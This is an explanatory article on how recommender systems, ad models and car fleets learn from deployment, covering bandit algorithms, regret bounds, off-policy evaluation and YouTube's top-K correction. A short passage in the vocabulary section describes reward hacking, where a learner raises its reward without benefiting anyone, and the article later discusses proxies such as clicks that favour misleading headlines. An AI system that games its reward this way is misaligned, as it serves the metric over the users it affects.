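# What recommender systems and self-driving fleets show about learning from deployment

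## What it means to learn from deployment

Deployment learning means improving a system with data from its own use in the world. Recommender systems, the software that picks which articles, videos or products a person sees on a website, have a steady supply of such data because every visitor either clicks on what the site offers or passes over it. Advertising systems work in much the same way, and companies have trained both on live user behaviour since the 2000s. Since the mid-2010s, Tesla and other carmakers have collected recordings from cars on ordinary roads and used them to build driving software.

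The definition covers systems that adjust themselves within minutes of a click as well as systems that change only when an engineer decides they should.

### One cycle on a news page, one cycle on the road

*Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes a news recommender that Yahoo was running on one of its main portals in 2008. Human editors kept a pool of 16 live articles, which typically lasted six to eight hours, and the software chose which one took the most prominent slot. Servers logged every view and click. Every five minutes the software used the new entries to re-estimate each article's click-through rate, the share of views that end in a click, and for the next five minutes it gave the slot to the article with the highest estimate. The estimates had to be updated often because an article's click-through rate changed quickly, falling as more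 visitors had already seen it and varying with the time of day.

If the software in such a loop shows only the article it currently ranks highest, it collects no clicks on the others and cannot detect when one of them has become the better choice. Yahoo therefore set aside a small random group of visitors who saw the articles in rotation, which gave roughly 300 to 400 views per article every five minutes. An article that did well enough there to beat the current leader moved into the main slot. Choosing an option in order to learn about it, even though it may not be the best one found so far, is called exploration, and bandit algorithms are methods for deciding how much to explore. In a month of live tests, the software's choices drew 30 to 60% more clicks per view than the editors' choices.

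A fleet of cars goes through a slower cycle. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) described Tesla's version in the week the company switched on Autopilot, a feature that steers and changes lanes under a driver's supervision. Tesla's recent cars had a front camera, a radar and 12 other sensors, and sent their recordings to the company over a permanent wireless connection. Tesla selected recordings of drives that used the new steering and lane-changing functions, trained its algorithms on them, tested the result and put it into an upcoming software update. The updated cars then recorded more driving.

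Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, summed this up at the launch: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Taken literally, that is a little misleading, because in the process Fehrenbacher described, no car learns while it drives. The company does the training centrally and copies the result to every car, so what one car records improves the fleet, including that car, only with the next update. The driving cycle is also harder to complete than the news recommendation cycle. A click arrives within minutes and serves as its own label, whereas an hour of video has no labels showing which moments matter or what the right action would have been. Mistakes are also more serious, since a poor choice of article loses Yahoo a click but a poor lane change can injure someone. That is a good reason to test the system after training and before release.

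### The working vocabulary

Online learning means updating a model continuously or at short intervals as new feedback arrives, instead of training it once on a fixed dataset. Google's search advertising is a standard example. An auction decides which ads appear beside a search, and one of its inputs is the estimated probability that the user will click. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, gave the arithmetic. The model holds a list of weights *w*, one for each feature of the query and the ad. For a new case with features *x* it predicts a click probability *p* = σ(*w*·*x*), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The user then clicks (*y* = 1) or does not (*y* = 0), and in the simplest version of the method the model changes its weights by

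*w* ← *w* − η(*p* − *y*)*x*,

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the prediction was 0.10 and the user clicked. The error *p* − *y* is −0.90, and the weight of every feature present in that case goes up by 0.9η. Had the user not clicked, those weights would have gone down by 0.1η. A surprise moves the model a lot and a confirmed expectation hardly moves it. Google used a refinement of this rule that keeps most weights at exactly zero to save memory, and the model needs to see each example only once.

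A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action, such as "show the article with the highest estimate". A reward is a number that scores what followed. The company picks the reward, and that choice shapes the policy. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Cursor engineers Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from the company's code editor, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. A policy that maximizes this reward will therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company that thought interruptions were more annoying would choose a larger penalty, and its product would make fewer suggestions.

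Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that actions which brought high rewards become more likely. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce recorded human behaviour and needs no reward. Musk's remark that each Autopilot driver becomes an "expert trainer" for the system suggests imitation, in which the system copies the human's driving. A model trained this way can reproduce people's bad habits as well as their skill. Reinforcement learning can find actions that no person demonstrated, but some of these may raise the reward without benefiting anyone, which researchers call reward hacking.

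That failure is possible because the reward is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of the goal people care about. For recommenders the usual proxy is engagement, meaning user activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google's ad engineers, describes clicks as a signal that companies often use for how useful an ad is to the user. Clicks are a reasonable signal because people seldom click on things that don't interest them, but people also click on misleading headlines.

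### Who does the updating

Accounts of learning from deployment often run together three arrangements that differ in who or what makes the change.

In **automatic updating**, software makes the routine changes. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built its Monolith system for this purpose. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) explains that the system matches each user action with a stored record of the features behind the recommendation, turns the pair into a training example and immediately adjusts a training copy of the model. About every minute, it sends the changed numbers, which mostly describe particular users and items, to the copy that serves users. The layers that all users share change slowly, and ByteDance refreshes them once a day.

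**Periodic retraining** uses the same kind of data with a delay. Engineers store the logs, later train a new version on them, and release it. Tesla's 2015 cycle worked this way, as do several recent systems built on language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Shopify, the e-commerce company, describes a deployed frontier model as "frozen", so what its engineers learn from production goes into the prompts and code around the model. Shopify therefore periodically trains that experience into the weights of its own model. Such systems can collect far less feedback than a news page. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 495 negative samples in three months from an assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees of the chipmaker NVIDIA, then analysed them for causes of failure. Yahoo's random group produced about that many views of a single article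 in under ten minutes.

In **engineering by experiment**, people do the learning. Someone has an idea for a change, the company runs an A/B test (a randomized experiment that gives different users different versions and compares the outcomes), and managers keep the change if the numbers improve. They use the deployment data to choose among ideas people already had.

Large companies use these arrangements together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes. Google's ad model learns continuously, in a single pass over clicks in the order they happened. According to Anil and colleagues, an important model of this kind may also have many dozens of engineers working on small improvements to it. If such a system predicts better after a year, the reason could be more clicks, fresher clicks or the engineers' changes, and it is impossible to tell which from the overall trend.

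Monolith's tests come closer to isolating the automatic part. Liu and colleagues took a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks, trained a model on the first five days and replayed the last two as if they were live. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50%. A model that stopped learning after the fifth day scored about 79.4%. Updates every five hours raised this to 79.66%, hourly updates to 79.78% and half-hourly updates to 79.80%. Continuing to learn therefore helped by less than half a percentage point, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. But in a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's own ad models, online training improved AUC over batch training by 14 to 18% on each of seven days. It is unclear why the two results differ so much. One guess is that the live product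 changed faster than the public dataset did.

If that guess is right, much of the benefit came from keeping the model current. Users' interests shift and items come and go, a problem engineers call concept drift, so a model that learns every minute may need those updates just to stay as good as it was. This is valuable to the company, but it is different from growing steadily more capable with use.

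### From banner ads to coding assistants

The idea is about as old as commercial web advertising. *Improvements in Practical Aspects of Optimally Scheduling Web Advertising* (Nakamura, 2002) reviews work from 1999 and 2000 on choosing banner ads by their estimated click rates, including an experiment on a public website. In November 1999, Ferber, Ferber and colleagues filed a provisional patent application for a system that selects ads by their estimated click probability and the uncertainty of that estimate, an early step toward exploration. Search engines later used click estimates to rank ads. Overture, an early seller of search ads, ranked them by the advertiser's bid, while Google multiplied the bid by the estimated click probability, according to UC Davis' *A Look Back*. Yahoo's news system followed in 2008, and by 2013 Google's ad model was making billions of predictions a day and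 updating as clicks came in.

In October 2015, Tesla's announcement extended the idea from web pages to machines. It has since spread to other hardware, such as robots. *Learning while Deploying*, a paper from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a fleet of robots whose pooled experience trains one policy, which a central computer periodically sends back to all of them.

Language model developers were late to adopt learning from deployment. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described Cursor's suggestion model and called their approach unusual. Cursor released new versions throughout the day, while most providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers and released a new model every few months. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported a similar approach for a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks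 by itself.

### Why people cite these systems, and what they want to know

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI laboratories waste their best data. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and says that hardly any of this work improves the model, although only real use reveals what organizations need and where the model goes wrong. Recommender systems and self-driving fleets are the obvious places to see what happens when companies do learn from use. Both kinds of system have run for years at enormous scale, and the companies have published a fair amount about them. Their methods are also relevant to newer AI systems. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that recommenders in production already log interactions, run A/B tests and trigger model updates, though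 the feedback is often sparse, delayed and ambiguous.

Patel also gives a reason for caution. The online learners that companies have shipped so far each learned one thing from millions of users, such as which edits programmers accept. An assistant that learns how a particular office works would have to learn much more from far fewer examples.

How much we can conclude from the precedents depends on how large the returns from deployment data were, whether those returns levelled off, and how systems came to optimize a proxy instead of the goal. The second question needs care because people use "plateau" to mean at least three different things.

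One cause of a plateau is that each additional example helps less. Imagine a model whose error rate halves with every tenfold increase in data. Going from 8% to 4% might take a million examples, reaching 2% ten million, and reaching 1% a hundred million. Anil and colleagues report a version of this at Google, where the marginal value of more historical clicks "goes toward zero" and eventually falls below the expense of the computing. Google therefore trains on recent data and discards many of the less informative examples. This plateau is partly economic, so cheaper computing would move it.

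More data cannot raise a hard ceiling on performance. Yahoo reached one when it tried to choose different articles for different groups of readers. The models that used age and gender drew no more clicks than the model that picked the most popular article for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to the editors, who wrote for a general audience. When an article appealed especially to one group, the pool usually held another that was more popular with every group. Even perfect targeting by age and gender would have raised clicks by only about 1%. A more varied pool than these 16 articles would have raised the ceiling. Cursor's engineers describe a ceiling that is harder to raise, because the code on the screen sometimes doesn't contain enough information for even a perfect model to know what the programmer will do next.

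Finally, a metric can stop being informative. With the first version of its coding assistant, Copilot, GitHub aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. The company therefore began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. The acceptance rate could have kept rising after the product had stopped improving. A product can also improve in ways that its metric does not capture.

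Whether a system looks stalled can depend on the measure. Yahoo's group-based models predicted past clicks better than the simple model did but got no more clicks in live use. An engineer who watched only the prediction scores would have reported progress. The problem was the choice of articles, but someone who watched only the clicks might have blamed the learning algorithm.

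## How a contextual bandit learns, and what theory says about its returns

Yahoo's 2008 recommender estimated one click-through rate per article and showed the current leader to everyone. A contextual bandit tries to choose separately for each visitor. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines learns what each one pays only by playing it, and every play on a poor machine costs money. The "context" is whatever the software knows about the situation before it chooses.

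In each round of learning, the software observes a context, picks one of the available actions, receives a reward for it and updates its estimates. The reward doesn't show what the other actions would have earned, which makes the problem harder than ordinary supervised learning. If a model mistakes a dog for a cat, the label supplies the right answer, but a visitor ignoring a sports article doesn't reveal whether a politics article would have done better.

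### LinUCB, step by step

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, presented LinUCB, an algorithm for choosing the lead story on Yahoo's front page. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, the top of the range in which an article's true click-through rate probably lies. For each visitor, LinUCB gives every article *a* the score

θ̂ₐ·*x* + α√(*x*ᵀ*A*ₐ⁻¹*x*)

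and shows the article with the highest score.

Here *x* is a list of *d* numbers describing the visitor. Yahoo used six. Five measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, and the sixth was always 1. The first term is the predicted chance of a click, which is the sum of those numbers weighted by θ̂ₐ, the list of weights for article *a*. The second term is the bonus for uncertainty.

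*A*ₐ is a *d*-by-*d* matrix that records what kinds of visitors have seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Each time the software shows the article to a visitor *x*, it adds *xx*ᵀ, the products of all pairs of numbers in *x*, to *A*ₐ. It also adds *rx* to the vector *b*ₐ, which starts at zero, where the reward *r* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The weights are θ̂ₐ = *A*ₐ⁻¹*b*ₐ, a least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero.

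Suppose *x* is just the number 1. After *n* views, the matrix *A*ₐ equals *n* + 1, the estimate is clicks divided by *n* + 1, and the bonus is α/√(*n* + 1). If *x* instead records only whether the visitor is a student or a pensioner, the bonus has the same form, but *n* counts only views by that visitor's group. Ten thousand views by pensioners therefore do not change the bonus for students.

The constant α sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Li and colleagues derive a value, 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), at which the bonus covers the estimation error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, that is about 2.4. This value may be larger than necessary in practice, so they tuned α on a day of logged visits. On another week of logs, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the visitor's features.

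Suppose article A has a click rate of 4% over 10,000 views and article B has 3% over 100 views. For simplicity, let the bonus be one standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.2 percentage points for A and 1.7 for B. The scores are then about 4.2% for A and 4.7% for B, so the software shows B. If B's rate stays at 3%, its score falls below A's after roughly another 100 views, and showing B instead of A has lost about one click. If B's true rate is 5%, the software gains an extra click per hundred views for as long as B stays up.

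Epsilon-greedy is simpler and ignores uncertainty. It usually shows the article with the best estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. With ε at 10% and 20 articles in the pool, B would reach one visitor in 200, so those 100 extra views would take 20,000 visits. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) names Thompson sampling and UCB as the two dominant approaches. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each article from its current probability distribution and shows the article with the highest draw. If we approximate both distributions by bell curves, B wins about 28% of the draws. As data accumulates, the distributions narrow and exploration declines by itself.

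### Why regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds

Regret is the total reward lost so far compared with always following the best available policy. In *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2011) proved that a variant of LinUCB has regret of at most about √(*Td*) after *T* rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret on every problem of this type. They analysed a variant because LinUCB's predictions depend on its own earlier outcomes, which violates the independence the proof needs. For LinUCB itself, *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) lists the weaker bound of *d*√*T*.

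The square root comes from sampling error. After *n* observations, an estimate is typically off by about 1/√*n*. The learner therefore mostly confuses actions whose rewards differ by about that much, and its *n*th choice loses about 1/√*n* in expected reward. Adding these losses from 1 to *T* gives about 2√*T*. Improving on this is hard because no method can reliably distinguish two articles within *T* rounds if their click rates differ by only 1/√*T*. Choosing the worse article every round loses *T* × 1/√*T* = √*T* expected clicks.

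The average loss per choice is the total divided by *T*, so it shrinks as 1/√*T*, and halving it takes four times the data. If a recommender has lost 100 clicks after 10,000 visits, or one per hundred, it will have lost 200 after 40,000 visits, or one per two hundred. It needs a million visits to reach one per thousand. The 1/√*T* rate is a worst case over all possible problems. If there is no context and the best action leads by a fixed margin, regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*, because the learner eventually chooses the best action almost every time.

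Twice as many features require twice as many rounds for the same average loss. When each of *K* articles has its own weights, as in the formula above, the bound becomes √(*KdT*), which is tolerable for 20 articles but hopeless for a catalogue of a million videos. Aouali's method uses what items have in common, such as a category, so that a click on one item also updates the estimates for similar ones. The resulting bound replaces *K* with a smaller "effective" number of actions.

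### When tastes drift and items expire

These guarantees rest on assumptions that a live service breaks. The reward must be a weighted sum of the features, with weights that stay the same. The √(*KdT*) bound also needs a fixed set of articles. The reward must arrive before the next choice, but in practice it can take anything from seconds to days. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's system for running contextual bandits. Clicks on clickbait arrive quickly, which can temporarily bias a learner towards it, so the system holds every example back for the same length of time before training on it.

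Returns also depend on how much the expected rewards drift. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measured drift by a variation budget *V*, the largest change in any action's expected reward in each round, summed over all *T* rounds. They proved that with *K* actions, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order (*KV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in *K*.

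A rough argument gives the same formula. Suppose the learner uses only its last *w* observations, spread over *K* actions. Its sampling error is then about √(*K*/*w*), and tastes have moved by about *wV*/*T* since the start of the window. A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the error from changing tastes. The best window length makes the two errors equal, at about (*KV*/*T*)^(1/3) per round, and multiplying by *T* gives the total.

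If *V* stays fixed while *T* grows, the average loss shrinks as 1/*T*^(1/3), and halving it takes eight times the data instead of four. If tastes keep changing at a steady rate, *V* grows along with *T* and the average loss levels off above zero, so accumulating old logs no longer helps. More visitors per hour would help, because tastes would change less between visits, but by this formula a service needs eight times the traffic to halve its loss. This is one reason to expect a very large service to have a lasting advantage over a small one, though the advantage is modest relative to the difference in size.

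Drift causes regret even without noise. In *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) studied the extreme case in which a single observation reveals an action's current reward exactly. Regret still grows, because the software has to keep rechecking the actions it has stopped choosing. Zhang also proved that a single policy that has to cope with every level of change can do worse than one that has a reliable limit on how much will change, by a factor that grows with the fourth root of *T*/*K*.

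More exploration does not always help. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) showed in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that Thompson sampling can perform poorly in changing environments, because it explores without regard to how soon the information will be out of date. Their alternative, predictive sampling, gives low priority to information that will soon be useless, and it outperformed Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated.

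New items create a similar floor. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) models ads that each disappear with probability *p* after every round and are replaced by new ads of unknown quality. If the ads' payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can earn more than 1/(1 + √*p*) per round on average. This limit is 0.91 for ads that last 100 rounds on average and 0.99 for ads that last 10,000. The learner always has to use part of each ad's life to find out whether it is good, and this knowledge is lost when the ad disappears. Settling for a reasonably good ad often earns more than searching for the best one. In simulations with 1,000 ads, a standard UCB algorithm spent almost all its time exploring and lost about 0.5 per round.

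The proof assumes that a new ad's quality can't be predicted in advance. A model that can predict it from the text or the advertiser's record starts with a better guess, and what it learns about making those predictions carries over to new ads. So a recommender may have reached the limit of what it can learn about individual items and still be getting better at predicting the quality of new ones.

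### Estimating a policy that never ran

Live exploration is slow and annoys some visitors, so companies would like to test new policies on logs collected under old ones. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it is difficult because the logs contain clicks only for the articles the old policy showed.

The standard solution, inverse propensity scoring, works only if the old rule chose partly at random and the probability *p* of each choice was recorded. It scores a new policy by keeping only the visits where that policy would have made the same choice as the old rule, dividing each reward *r* by its *p*, and dividing the sum by the total number of visits *N*. Each visit is kept with probability *p* and its reward is multiplied by 1/*p*, so on average it contributes *p* × *r*/*p* = *r*, which is what the new policy would have earned there.

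Imagine a news page that has been showing a politics story to a random 80% of its visitors and a sports story to the other 20%. The editors wonder about showing politics in the morning and sport in the evening. The log covers 1,000 visits:

| Time | Story shown | *p* | Views | Clicks | Same choice as new policy? | Clicks ÷ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Politics | 0.8 | 400 | 20 | Yes | 25 |
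| Morning | Sport | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | No | – |
| Evening | Politics | 0.8 | 400 | 12 | No | – |
| Evening | Sport | 0.2 | 100 | 6 | Yes | 30 |

The old rule earned 40 clicks, a rate of 4%. The estimate for the new policy is (25 + 30)/1,000, or 5.5%, even though the page never ran that policy. Simply averaging the matching visits would give 26/500, or 5.2%, which is too low because the log contains few evening views of the sports story.

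The same log can score any number of other policies. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues show that the error across all of them grows only with the logarithm of their number, and they cite a calculation in which evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. This depends on randomness in the logged choices. LinUCB always shows the top-scoring article, so its logs don't show what a different choice would have earned from the same visitor. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling choose partly at random, so their logs are more useful for scoring other policies.

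Inverse propensity scoring in this form suits a fixed policy, but a bandit algorithm changes as it learns. To evaluate such algorithms, Li, Chu and colleagues (2011) used a method called replay in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Replay needs a log in which the software chose every article with equal probability. The tester goes through the log in order and has the algorithm choose an article for each visitor. If the choice matches the log, the algorithm receives the recorded reward and updates itself. If not, the tester skips the entry without updating the algorithm. With *K* articles, one entry in *K* matches on average, so 40 million logged Yahoo visits and about 20 articles yield roughly two million usable rounds.

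The Yahoo team found that daily click rates from replay were very close to the live rates once they counted a visitor's repeated views of the same lead story as one. Live visitors often saw the same story several times and probably became less likely to click on it, so their visits were not independent, as the mathematics assumes they are.

### Large catalogues and long sequences

Dividing by *p* makes the estimate imprecise when *p* is small. Suppose the old rule chose evenly among *K* articles and the new policy's true click rate is *q*. On average, only one visit in *K* matches the new policy's choice, and each click on those visits counts *K* times, so the standard error over *N* visits is about √(*Kq*/*N*). With a million visits, a true rate of 5% and 10 articles, that is 0.07 percentage points. With 10,000 articles it is 2.2 points, nearly half the rate the company wants to measure.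 *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) reports experiments in which going from 10 to 5,000 actions on the same amount of data raised the estimator's mean squared error more than 300-fold. If the old rule never showed an article, the estimate leaves out the clicks that article would have received, and collecting a longer log under the same rule does not fix this.

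In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor without an assumption about how the actions are related. Saito and Joachims assume that similar items have similar effects and compute the weights from features such as a film's genre. The log may contain few views of a particular thriller but many views of thrillers overall. If genre captures everything about a film that affects the reward, the estimate stays unbiased. Otherwise it gains some bias in exchange for less variance, which can still be worthwhile.

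Aouali found that when a policy is trained on such estimates with a very large action set, the main obstacle can be optimization, because the objective has wide flat regions where gradient-based training gets stuck. On datasets with up to a million actions, simpler objectives that were easier to optimize gave better policies than more sophisticated estimators.

The number of possible actions also grows exponentially with the number of items shown together on a page. Five slots with 20 candidates each allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different pages. *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) proposes dividing by the probability of the item in each slot instead of the probability of the whole page. The variance then grows with the total number of candidates across the slots, here 100, instead of the number of possible pages. The method requires the slots to contribute separately to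 the reward, which is doubtful if two of them show nearly the same story.

Policies that make sequences of choices are harder still to evaluate. A bandit ignores how one choice affects later ones, but a recommendation can also influence what the visitor wants tomorrow, and a steering decision determines where the car is a second later. To score a new policy on whole sequences, the estimator has to multiply the probability ratios of all the steps. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps. Only about one sequence in a million would match the new policy at every step, and that sequence would get a weight of about a million. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some extra assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

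Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Some methods reduce it, for instance by weighting the situations a policy reaches instead of its entire history. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found conditions under which such methods turn exponential growth in variance into polynomial growth, but also that they don't always reduce the variance over a finite number of steps. Long sequences also make it hard to assign credit. If a reader cancels a subscription in March, any of the winter's recommendations could be to blame. Bandits don't have this problem because each reward belongs to one choice. We can therefore infer little from the square-root guarantees about systems whose actions have delayed and combined effects.

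### Low regret on the wrong thing

Even where all the assumptions hold, regret only compares the learner with the best policy in a class that the designers chose. Suppose half of a site's readers click only on sport, the other half only on politics, and each half clicks 10% of the time when shown its subject. If the class contains only policies that show everyone the same article, the best of them gets a click 5% of the time. A learner can have no regret against that class and still get half the clicks that a personalized policy would. Similarly, Besbes and colleagues point out that an algorithm can do well against the best single action and very badly against a benchmark that switches actions as tastes change.

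Learning with a richer class of policies takes surprisingly little extra data. For one general algorithm, the bound on regret grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, so going from a thousand policies to a million raises it by about 40%. Computation is often the bigger problem. Chu and colleagues note that applying this algorithm to linear policies would take time exponential in the number of features.

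Designers also choose the reward, and more data can't correct a poor choice. Suppose 6% of visitors click a misleading headline and 4% click a useful article. If the reward is clicks, the best policy always shows the misleading headline, and each showing of the useful article counts in the theory as a loss of two percentage points. A better algorithm will find the misleading headline sooner. Only experiments can show how far clicks diverge from users' interests.

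With randomized logs, a company can score the same policies again on outcomes other than clicks, such as whether the visitor finished the article or came back the next day. It doesn't need to collect new data, provided it recorded those outcomes along with the clicks.

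## Live tests of bandits and reinforcement learning in recommenders

How much a learning algorithm adds depends heavily on what it replaces. Yahoo's 2010 test of LinUCB shows this because Li and colleagues ran many algorithms over the same week of logs, which covered about 36 million visits in which Yahoo had shown random articles. They reported each algorithm's click rate as a multiple of the rate from random choice.

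The size of LinUCB's gain depended on the baseline, even with the same visits and the same metric. LinUCB scored 1.795, an 80% gain over random choice. The 12.5% gain is over an epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored who the visitor was and scored 1.596. Another algorithm sorted visitors into five groups with similar tastes and ran a simple bandit for each group. It scored 1.781, so LinUCB's lead over it was only 0.8%, which may be noise.

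A policy that picked articles with perfect hindsight, but without using information about the visitor, would have scored 1.615, and the epsilon-greedy bandit reached 97% of that. Targeting by age and gender had not helped in 2008, but the 2010 groups also used about 1,000 categories of past behaviour on Yahoo's sites, which were evidently more useful.

The team also reran the tests with less data to learn from. LinUCB scored 1.382 with 1% of the data, 1.655 with 10% and 1.795 with all of it. The first tenfold increase in data raised clicks by 20%, and the second raised them by 8%.

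### Microsoft's gains over human editors

Yahoo's numbers come from replayed logs, but Microsoft tested its contextual bandit system, the Decision Service, on live visitors to its news site MSN. A two-week A/B test compared the system with the order chosen by MSN's editors, which had beaten earlier machine learning attempts. Agarwal and colleagues report that clicks per view rose by more than 25% on one block of the homepage, the Slate, and by 5.3% on another, the Panel, which gets ten times as much traffic. If both blocks started with the same click rate, the Panel produced about twice as many extra clicks as the Slate, and clicks per view across the two blocks rose by about 7%. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or rose.

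Two outside customers had far less traffic. Complex, a media site with about 35,000 events a day, got over 30% more clicks than with its editors' choices, although the daily gain ranged from 7% to 112%. TrackRevenue, which chooses landing pages for ads, earned 18% more revenue. Its baseline was already an epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored context, so the 18%, like Yahoo's 12.5%, is roughly the gain from using context.

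These systems learned quickly, but their policies went out of date within days. When the team fed a day of MSN's logs to a new policy, it overtook the editors after 65,000 decisions, about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests per second, and led by 42% at the end of the day. But a policy that stopped learning after one day earned 73% as many clicks on the second day as a policy trained on that day, and 46% as many on the third day as one trained on the third. If a fresh policy always beats the editors by 25%, the frozen one would be about 9% worse than the editors after one day and 42% worse after two. As with ByteDance's ad model, most of the benefit seems to have come from keeping up with change.

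Microsoft turned the research system into a product, releasing a public preview in May 2017. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its later release as Personalizer, a cloud service that other companies could build into their own sites. Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on September 20, 2023 and set the service's retirement for October 1, 2026, according to its *Personalizer documentation* and *Ending Support in 2026*. The retirement suggests that gains of 18 to 30% for early customers were not enough to keep the product going, but it isn't evidence that the method stopped working, since low sales, support costs or a change of strategy could each explain it.

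### YouTube's recommender and the top-K correction

YouTube had a much stronger baseline. In its existing recommender, many models called candidate generators each selected videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model ranked them. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019) applied reinforcement learning to one of these generators.

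REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For a given user, the model assigns each video *a* a probability π(*a*) of being recommended. After a recommendation, the algorithm changes the model's weights to make that video more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward *R* that followed. YouTube calculated *R* from the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.

However, the logs mostly record choices made by earlier versions of the model and by the other candidate generators. If these systems often showed a video, it had many chances to earn a reward, so the new model learns to recommend it even if other videos are better. Chen and colleagues simulated this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that favoured the least valuable ones. Without a correction, the new policy chose each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy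 had shown it. That earns 5.5 points per recommendation on average, compared with 4 for the old policy and 10 for the best possible one.

The standard off-policy correction multiplies each update by π(*a*)/β(*a*), where β(*a*) is the probability that the old policies would have chosen the video. This is the same idea as inverse propensity scoring. YouTube could not log β, partly because the team did not control all the other models, so a second part of the network estimated it. In the simulation, the corrected policy found the best item. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for every later step. The team left those out, which added some bias but avoided the enormous variance that long sequences cause. They also capped each remaining ratio at *e*³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to *e*⁵, or about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

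This correction trains the model to find the single best video, but YouTube shows a whole page of them. Suppose the software draws *K* times from the model's probabilities and removes duplicates. The chance that a video appears at least once is

α(*a*) = 1 − (1 − π(*a*))^*K*.

The top-K correction raises α instead of π, which multiplies each update by the derivative of α with respect to π:

*K*(1 − π(*a*))^(*K* − 1).

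YouTube used *K* = 16. A video with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing, and the extra factor makes its update almost 14 times as large. At a probability of 10%, the video appears 81% of the time and the factor is 3.3. At 30%, it is almost certain to appear and the factor is below 0.1, so training largely stops raising its probability and leaves some for other good videos. In a second simulation, with two items worth 10 and 9 points and eight items worth 1, the standard correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, while the top-*K* version also kept a substantial share on the second-best.

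Chen and colleagues ran live A/B tests that compared each change with the version then in production, mainly on the time users spent watching videos. The standard correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most frequently nominated videos, but it did not significantly change viewing time. Users watched 0.53% more videos, which the team took as a sign of greater enjoyment. But because total viewing time was flat, users also spent slightly less time on each video.

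Adding the top-K correction to one candidate generator raised total viewing time by 0.85%, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. In a later test, setting *K* back to 1, which removes the top-K correction, cut viewing time by 0.66%. The correction for biased logs had looked important in simulation, but by itself it had no detectable effect on viewing time.

### What exploration costs and what it earns

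A company can measure the harm from exploration separately from its benefit. By default, MSN chose articles at random a third of the time, which is acceptable when editors have approved every article. YouTube ruled out purely random recommendations because some would be inappropriate. Its software instead sampled from the top candidates according to the model's probabilities, so the most probable videos still came up most often. This made no significant difference to viewing time compared with always showing the most probable videos.

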